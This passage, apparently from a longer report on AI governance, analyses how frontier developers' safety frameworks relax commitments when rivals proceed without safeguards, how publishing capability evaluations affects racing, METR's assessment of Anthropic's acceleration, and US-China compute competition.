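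Laws usually add obligations in steps rather than gradually. Splitting one obligation that costs 5 into five steps that cost 1 each would give companies five places to stop. More of them might stop short of what they wanted to build, but each would fall short by at most 1.4 units instead of 3.2.

These designs affect where developers stop but leave most of the reward for getting there first. Anthropic has suggested a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model for its own capability research, which would slow the next step slightly even for the leader. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers limits on research itself, such as compute caps, to limits on models. While developers wait below a capability limit, they can keep discovering better ways to train, a problem that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also takes from Anthropic's reply.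 When the limit lifts, they could use all those discoveries at once.

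## What happens to a company's threshold when a rival crosses it first?

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model above a certain capability threshold until it has a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no such filter. The company can keep its promise and perhaps lose customers while it finishes the filter, or it can break the promise. Its safety framework may also contain an adjustment clause, which lets it relax its promises if a rival proceeds without comparable safeguards.

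### OpenAI's clause

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, and to start helping that project. Its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, barred it from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it change its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

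Public acknowledgment constrains the company because it lets others check its reasoning. The last condition is weaker, since a company can easily be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared, and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks.

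OpenAI has since published a separate document on how it complies with Californian and European law, but it still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. If a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company can still use any exceptions in it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser. It recommended its safeguards for the whole industry and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, so the company might not adopt them even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

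Meta's framework, published the same month, included the comparison with rivals in the threshold itself. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enabled that scenario, Meta could argue that its own model had not crossed the threshold, and so would not need to relax any promise.

xAI's August 2025 framework allowed the company to weigh a model's expected benefits against the risk that a benchmark indicated. Its example was a model that could help hackers but would help defenders more. A rival's conduct could also affect this calculation, because a new model seems to add less harm when the danger already exists.

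### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It repeated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

Anthropic's promise has had exceptions since the 2023 version, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, a footnote added an exception for ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its models would add little risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

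On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that set the threshold and dropped the promise to pause. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models, but Anthropic was already publishing reports on those risks, which makes the timing look less suspicious.

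The company gave competition as a reason. An executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reported. A company statement also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

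These statements are more direct evidence of competitive pressure than most of what former employees have said, because the company itself named its rivals as a reason to weaken a promise. They do not show that it removed a safeguard. Even so, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some no longer gave any weight to AI companies' safety promises.

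### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic now separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. An appendix adds three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as crossing its threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
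|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model, but Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can strongly argue that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying as needed |
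| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of the three requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its managers.

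OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix also differ on what happens when the company can't find out what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements stay in force, while Anthropic's promises to delay do not apply. Anthropic expects to lack the necessary information in many cases.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed up further. In the policy's example, more compute and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by 9 in a normal year. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two such years into one, multiplying effective compute by 81.

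Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026, and the new wording excludes AI tools that merely offset a slowdown elsewhere, however much they help. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed.

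On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold. According to the filing Zinner quotes, the company reached this conclusion from its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not from anything current models had shown. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but outsiders can't check the forecast because Anthropic has not published enough of the evidence behind it.

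Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to slow down. The policy instead calls for the company to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, use AI systems to search those logs for threats, assess alignment systematically, and produce externally reviewed risk reports. It also calls for an internal team that finds more ways around the company's safeguards than outside bug hunters do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached a version of this last goal, for chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October, before it announced that it had met the threshold.

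Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads would apply only if there were clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. That would be hard to establish, because OpenAI ranked second on Artificial Analysis's index a week later.

Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, based on its October filing, Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from admitting embedded evaluators. Anthropic also described self-improving AI in the filing as essential to keeping up with rivals. Yet Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The policy did not require this pause. A company can therefore do more than it promised, but rivals and the public can't rely on a voluntary pause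 in advance.

Between the two announcements, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges." Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) dates the statement to 18 November. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained, but it fits the November determination better because Zinner found no announcement of it outside the filing.

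### When the danger is already there

Adjustment clauses rest on the marginal risk argument that releasing a model adds little danger if a rival's model already poses a similar one. This can be correct. If anyone can download a model that gives complete instructions for a weapon, a filter on a second model that could give the same instructions may protect nobody.

The argument becomes a problem when several developers use it in turn. Suppose A, B and C have equally capable models, and attackers look for the weakest filter. Using invented numbers, say the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% if every model has a full filter, 3% if the weakest filter is partial, and 5% if one model has no filter. Each additional model without a full filter adds 0.25 percentage points, because it gives attackers another target.

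| Step | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| All three models have full filters | 1% |
| C's tests wrongly put its new model below the threshold, so C releases it without a filter | 5% |
| B switches to a partial filter, which is cheaper and still better than C's | 5.25% |
| A does the same | 5.5% |
| C discovers its mistake and installs a full filter | 3.25% |

Each decision was defensible when the company made it. C trusted its tests, and A and B each added only a quarter of a point to the risk. But if A and B had kept their full filters, C's correction would have brought the risk back to 1%. Their two small changes now account for 2.25 points, and neither company can undo much of that alone. If B restores its filter and A does not, the risk falls only to 3%.

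A and B calculated correctly but treated C's mistake as permanent. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems." The word "unavoidably" is difficult to apply because a rival's missing filter may be avoidable if somebody tells the rival about it, or if customers or a regulator object.

The baseline for comparison can also rise over time. If each new model is allowed to add one point to the risk already on the market, ten releases can add ten points without any of them breaking the rule. Measuring each release against a fixed level of total risk would prevent this, but one developer could then use up the whole allowance and leave careful competitors unable to release anything.

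Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a body of financially disinterested trustees with the power to choose most of the board. These rules make the argument harder to use casually, but they don't limit how much risk the company may accept.

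### The case for an open condition

If a company makes a promise that no rival shares, the least careful developer may take the lead. Amodei applies this reasoning to states as well. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian governments must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

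The strength of this argument depends on who would take the lead. If the next company is almost as careful, the world loses little and gains some time when the leader waits. In Gan's model, restraint by one developer lowers the danger somewhat. But the model assumes that every developer has the same safety practices, so it can't show what happens when the leader is unusually careful.

Honesty is a better reason for a company to state the condition openly. If managers already know they would not pause while a rival pulled ahead, an unconditional promise misleads employees, customers and lawmakers. Lawmakers who believe the industry will stop by itself may see no need for a law. If the condition is stated openly, they can see that the companies' restraint depends on their competitors.

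Conditional promises can also help companies trust each other. In a stag hunt, "we will if you will" may be all they need, but the starting point matters. If two companies both have a clause like OpenAI's and learn nothing about each other, both promises stay in force. If each promises caution only after strong evidence that the other is already careful, both may wait for the other to go first. An honest condition can therefore also be a useful one, provided that the company starts out careful.

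### What a clause should require

A company should not relax a safeguard just because a rumor or a high benchmark score suggests that a rival has crossed the threshold. Independent testers should run the same dangerous-capability evaluation on both models, then spend equal effort trying to get around both sets of safeguards, since a rival may block harmful requests without publicizing how. Outside tests reveal little about protection against theft, so the company would need documents, an inspection or a credible insider before using a rival's weak protection as an excuse to relax its own safeguards.

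The company should then notify the rival and give it time to make a correction. In the example, 30 days might have been enough for C to find its mistake before A and B weakened their filters. The estimate of added risk should also cover the case where every other developer follows, because B's quarter of a point is much less reassuring once A has made the same calculation.

Any exception should cover only the safeguard that the rival lacks, and it should expire when the rival fixes the problem. For example, a rival's lack of a weapons filter doesn't justify weakening a company's protections against theft of its own model. An outside reviewer should have to approve the exception, because the company requesting it is losing customers and so has a financial interest in the decision.

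All of this takes time, and a company that has to wait two months for permission may break its promise. A short emergency exception could reduce that temptation by letting the company drop a safeguard first, then publish its evidence and restore the safeguard if the reviewer disagrees. People would still be exposed in the meantime, and some harms, such as the theft of a model, can't be reversed. A company should need the evidence before it drops a safeguard against those harms.

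## Does publishing capability test results speed up the race?

A company that wants to match its rivals' caution has to know what their models can do. Published test results help with that, but they also show who is ahead and by how much. A developer might respond to the same score by relaxing or by cutting its own testing short.

Publication could speed rivals up in several ways:

- It shows that something is possible. A rival that knows a problem has a solution can spend heavily on looking for one with less fear of finding nothing.
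- It shows who leads. A company that learns it is slightly behind may think one rushed release would put it in front.
- It gives developers a target. Once customers compare models by a single score, developers have a reason to train for that score.
- It attracts money from investors and attention from governments, which may decide that they are in a race too.

Publication could also slow a race by correcting exaggerated fears. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. Test results also give lawmakers measurements of danger on which to base regulation, and they let companies check each other's compliance with an agreement to stop at some level of capability.

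In Gan's model, publishing the research behind the scores, rather than just the scores, slows the race by removing the lead altogether.

### A narrow lead that everyone can see

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument against sharing information. It is the technical report behind the 2016 paper that Gan builds on. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

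Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1 and as good as the team's own success when *e* is 0.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and could expect to get about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if:

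*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or more simply, *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70% if the lead is 0.3 and 10% if the lead is 0.9.

If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, it can't respond to the gap between them and chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose μ/(2*e*), again up to 1. μ is the highest capability a team could have, with every level from 0 to μ equally likely. A high μ means that skill matters more than shortcuts.

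The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The race is safest when teams don't know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose from taking a shortcut on safety, since it will probably be beaten if it doesn't.

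Public knowledge is usually even worse, because the winner can be reckless whenever the teams are close in capability, and two strong teams can be close as easily as two weak ones. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. Doubling μ cuts the chance that both teams fall below a fixed level to a quarter of its previous value, but it cuts the chance that they fall within a fixed distance of each other only to about half.

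The fourth row is an exception: when enmity is moderate and shortcuts are powerful, publication lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues mention this in their text, although they write in their abstract, without qualification, that more information increases the danger. The comparison between the last two columns matters most for AI developers today. They already test their own models, so even if they kept the results secret, they would not be as uninformed as the developers in the third column.

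### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck in their model of two states racing for a dangerous technology. A quantity called deciseveness, *m*, determines how reliably the higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.1 higher has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 95% if *m* is 30.

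They simulate a race with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Publishing capabilities makes this race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. If luck matters a lot, a state that finds a rival close behind gains little by cutting safety, while one that finds itself far behind can still give up. Even in a very decisive race, publishing may do little harm. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which exclude luck, give a 49% chance of disaster at these settings whether capabilities are public or private.

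Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, when everyone knows what remains to be done. The top of the AI rankings changed within three weeks in autumn 2026, which suggests that a small lead doesn't yet do much to decide the race. If AI systems take over AI research, a lead of a few months could become permanent, so a kind of publication that is harmless now may later do harm.

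If we assume that the loser of the race also runs dangerous tests, each state benefits less from its own caution, and the risk rises whether or not capabilities are public. A wide gap can also be dangerous when the rivals are very hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, provided that it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work in which a larger gap made a race between bitter enemies more dangerous, so publishing a big lead would not calm such a race.

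Both *Racing to the Precipice* and the later model hold capabilities fixed. A team can learn that it is behind, but it can't copy a rival's idea or use the news to raise money. The teams also can't bluff or choose what to reveal. The two models are therefore useful for studying what happens when competitors learn who leads, but of little use for studying the other effects of publication.

### Missiles and satellites

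Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 intercontinental missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

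That may be true of how the race started, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning that its fear was exaggerated. Correcting such a fear doesn't necessarily stop a program that began because of it.

Sputnik is their example of disclosure making a race worse. Each side knew that the other had a satellite program, but President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957. The first American satellite followed less than four months later. The two cases are connected, because the rocket that carried Sputnik was a converted Soviet missile and its launch also made Khrushchev's boasts easier to believe.

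South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. The secrecy also kept outsiders from checking how safely the country was handling the weapons.

### DeepSeek, Mythos and a chart of task lengths

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with scores close to those of OpenAI's o1. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases," a direct statement that a rival's success had made the company hurry.

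It is harder to say how much the test scores contributed. DeepSeek had also published the model's parameters and an account of its training, and it charged far less than OpenAI. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after Altman's post, but he had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away. Investors first reacted by selling shares in Nvidia, which supplies AI developers with chips. Within two weeks, though, Alphabet and Amazon had announced larger spending plans.

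When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it published test results but limited access to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the results, the company attributed the jump in capability to human research and withheld the details. Rivals therefore learned that such a jump was possible, but not how to make it.

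A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model to vetted users. A week is too short to train a frontier model, so the announcement can at most have changed when or how OpenAI released it. Later reports that OpenAI trained aggressively to beat Anthropic at cybersecurity are consistent with OpenAI treating Mythos as a target, but OpenAI had commercial reasons to want that ability anyway.

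Partial publication can also alarm people more than the evidence warrants. Anthropic reported a staff survey suggesting that Mythos had made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to explain what the question was and how long people spent answering it. A rival that took the number at face value might have thought Anthropic was about to gain a permanent lead.

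METR's time-horizon chart plots the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In 2025 METR found that the length at which models succeed half the time had been doubling about every seven months. The venture capital firm Sequoia projected this trend forward in a January 2026 essay that urged founders to build companies around long-running agents. That is some evidence that test results attract money. Evidence that the chart sped up any frontier developer is much harder to find, perhaps because these companies already knew the trend from their own tests.

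In all of these cases, the news about a model came out at the same time as the model itself, a price or a product launch. Evaluators could separate the effects by publishing their results after random delays. If rivals brought launches forward when the results appeared rather than when the model did, the results would be the more likely cause.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a rare attempt to publish a conclusion about danger while withholding details that might help a competitor. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic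 let it use Claude for free.

The public basis for the estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is AECI, the company's benchmark index. METR calculated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

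Readers can't check that guess because, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might stop the acceleration, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

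The redactions hid Anthropic's methods more effectively than they hid the methods' success. Cotra worked backward from the published doubling to estimate how much faster researchers would have to be working. Capability grows through more compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labor and experiments matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find, and noted that Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve. Each step is uncertain, but even a rough estimate would help a rival decide whether to invest in automating its own research.

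The public heard a simpler version of METR's claim. The Associated Press story that Scripps News published as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the statement that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

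Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's risk analysis but has no veto over its publication, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which they did in this case. But redactions did not affect METR's conclusions in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Sato, who answered readers' questions about that evaluation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had already relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey.

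Some of what Anthropic withheld at other times would have been little use to a competitor. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic considered it plausible that the speedup exceeded 2. If Anthropic had published that doubt, the public would have learned that the company might already have crossed its own threshold, and rivals would have learned something about its lead but nothing about how to train a model.

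### How much to publish

| What the developer does | What stays hidden from rivals | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes scores, methods and evidence | Almost nothing | Protection for research secrets |
| Publishes after a delay | The current gap | A warning in time to act |
| Reports thresholds passed, without scores | How close the competitors are | Any sense of how near a model is to the line |
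| Tells only governments or evaluators | Nearly everything | Public scrutiny, and a check on rivals' fears |

Full publication lets companies learn safety methods from each other, a benefit that the race models leave out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that researchers at AI companies often study rivals' papers and risk reports to see how they handle alignment training or monitoring. Sharing such details privately is difficult, both socially and legally. Outside scientists can also use published evidence to judge whether an evaluator did a good job. But a detailed account of why a model improved can teach a rival how to improve its own.

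Delaying publication for longer hides more from competitors but makes the results less useful as a warning. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the length of task models can complete 80% of the time has been doubling every three to four months since 2024. If it doubles every four months, a result published three months late understates the current task length by about 40%. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release could not wait that long, so it would need the result privately before publication.

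Reporting only whether a model passed a threshold makes close competitors look alike. If the threshold is 80, models that score 81 and 99 both pass, and neither developer learns whether it has a narrow lead to defend. But this kind of reporting also hides when a model is just short of passing. Anthropic reported only "not yet" in August, which sounded more reassuring than the company's own estimate.

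Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the case for confidential disclosure. Some information about its models could help malicious actors, and details of compute and training are commercially sensitive, so Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. This approach depends on the evaluators' independence and judgment, which outsiders have less evidence to assess when details stay confidential. Telling only a government has another drawback, because officials who learn that a domestic company has a powerful new model may want to regulate it, or to use it before another state builds one.

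Hiding general capability scores achieves little for models already on sale, because a competitor can buy access and run the tests itself. Whether to publish scores matters more for unreleased models, such as the one on OpenAI's perplexity curve. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

It would be sensible to publish detailed evidence about dangers and safeguards while keeping training methods confidential. For an unreleased model, evaluators could promptly announce whether it had crossed a capability threshold, how close it was if it had not, and how sure they were. This would still reveal something about which developer leads, but the public would at least get the same warning as competitors, who can often guess the results.

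The developer should not be the only one deciding which evidence counts as a training secret. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least showed readers where the gaps were. An evaluator could also mark each redaction it thinks hides a risk rather than a method, and appeal those redactions to someone the company does not pay.

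## How do races between companies and between states differ, and which levers reach each?

American courts can fine both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Congress could order both to slow down on the same day. Nobody has that power over both the United States and China. The two races differ in other ways too:

| | Race between companies | Race between states |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | A handful of frontier developers, most of them American | Mainly the United States and China |
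| The prize | Customers, investment and staff | Economic and military strength, perhaps dominance |
| What losing means | Less revenue, departing staff, perhaps a takeover | Dependence on a rival or, at worst, being at its mercy |
| Who can enforce a rule | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Only the states themselves |
| What rivals can see | Released models, prices and financial filings | Data centers and published policies, but little of what the computers are doing |

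A company that falls behind can often catch up, as the quick changes at the top of the AI rankings suggest. A state may be able to catch up too, but its leaders could fear that a rival with much better AI would never allow it.

Commercial pressure works faster. According to Martin, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in September 2026 at valuations above $1 trillion. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, and AI shares fell in the days after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. A few days of trading can't show how much of the fall those calls caused, but it gave executives a new reason to worry about what slowing down would cost. Governments also have a stake, because AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, according to a projection Martin cites.

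### Measuring the gap with China

The pressure on each state to race depends on how close it thinks its rival is, and outsiders can measure computing power better than most other signs of progress. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, runs in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

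Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's working chips equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. The report projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. China has plenty of electricity, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, say could help it narrow the gap, but electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips.

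Comparing the biggest data centers leaves out computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays an estimate that foreign cloud services give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger and nearly that of Colossus 2. The rented capacity is probably spread across many customers, so it isn't equivalent to one huge training site. Satellite images cannot show who is renting computers in another country or for what purpose. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers.

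### How each race feeds the other

American companies and their investors often cite China when they oppose regulation at home. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data. Altman had used a similar argument in 2017. He reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

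A company's argument that regulation would give China the lead can be self-serving and still be right. A law that delayed every American developer by a year could give China the lead if the best Chinese developer was six months behind, but not if it was two years behind. A company that makes this argument should therefore give an estimate of how far behind Chinese developers are.

Governments treat AI companies as national assets. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" and calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of AI infrastructure and fewer state laws. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, used its success to defend looser rules for American companies, saying it showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI.

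The same thing can happen in reverse. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it closely resembles the American argument.

Competition between American companies can also speed up Chinese ones directly. Lawfare points out that AI knowledge leaks, because rivals copy it, reverse-engineer products or train their own models on a better model's answers.

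### Do export controls buy time?

Supporters of the US limits on chip exports to China hope that a longer American lead would leave more time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to work on alignment.

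The controls seem to have held China back. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, and says the controls limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up. One of these is access to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggling would roughly close the gap in memory, but Nvidia would still get about nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte.

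Chip exports could undo much of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The US government has already loosened its controls to allow some H200 sales. David Sacks has argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own.

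Controls may also make cooperation harder. An American official might see them as a way to gain time for safety, while a Chinese official might see them as an attempt to keep China weak. Both could be right, since the United States can use the same lead to slow down or to gain military superiority.

A lead over China doesn't by itself allow an American company to slow down. Suppose export controls keep the best Chinese developer twelve months behind, while OpenAI and Anthropic are one month apart. If either company spent six months on safety alone, it would end up months behind the other. They could spend most of the twelve months on safety only if both slowed down, and export controls don't require either to do so.

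### Does a US-China race to superintelligence exist?

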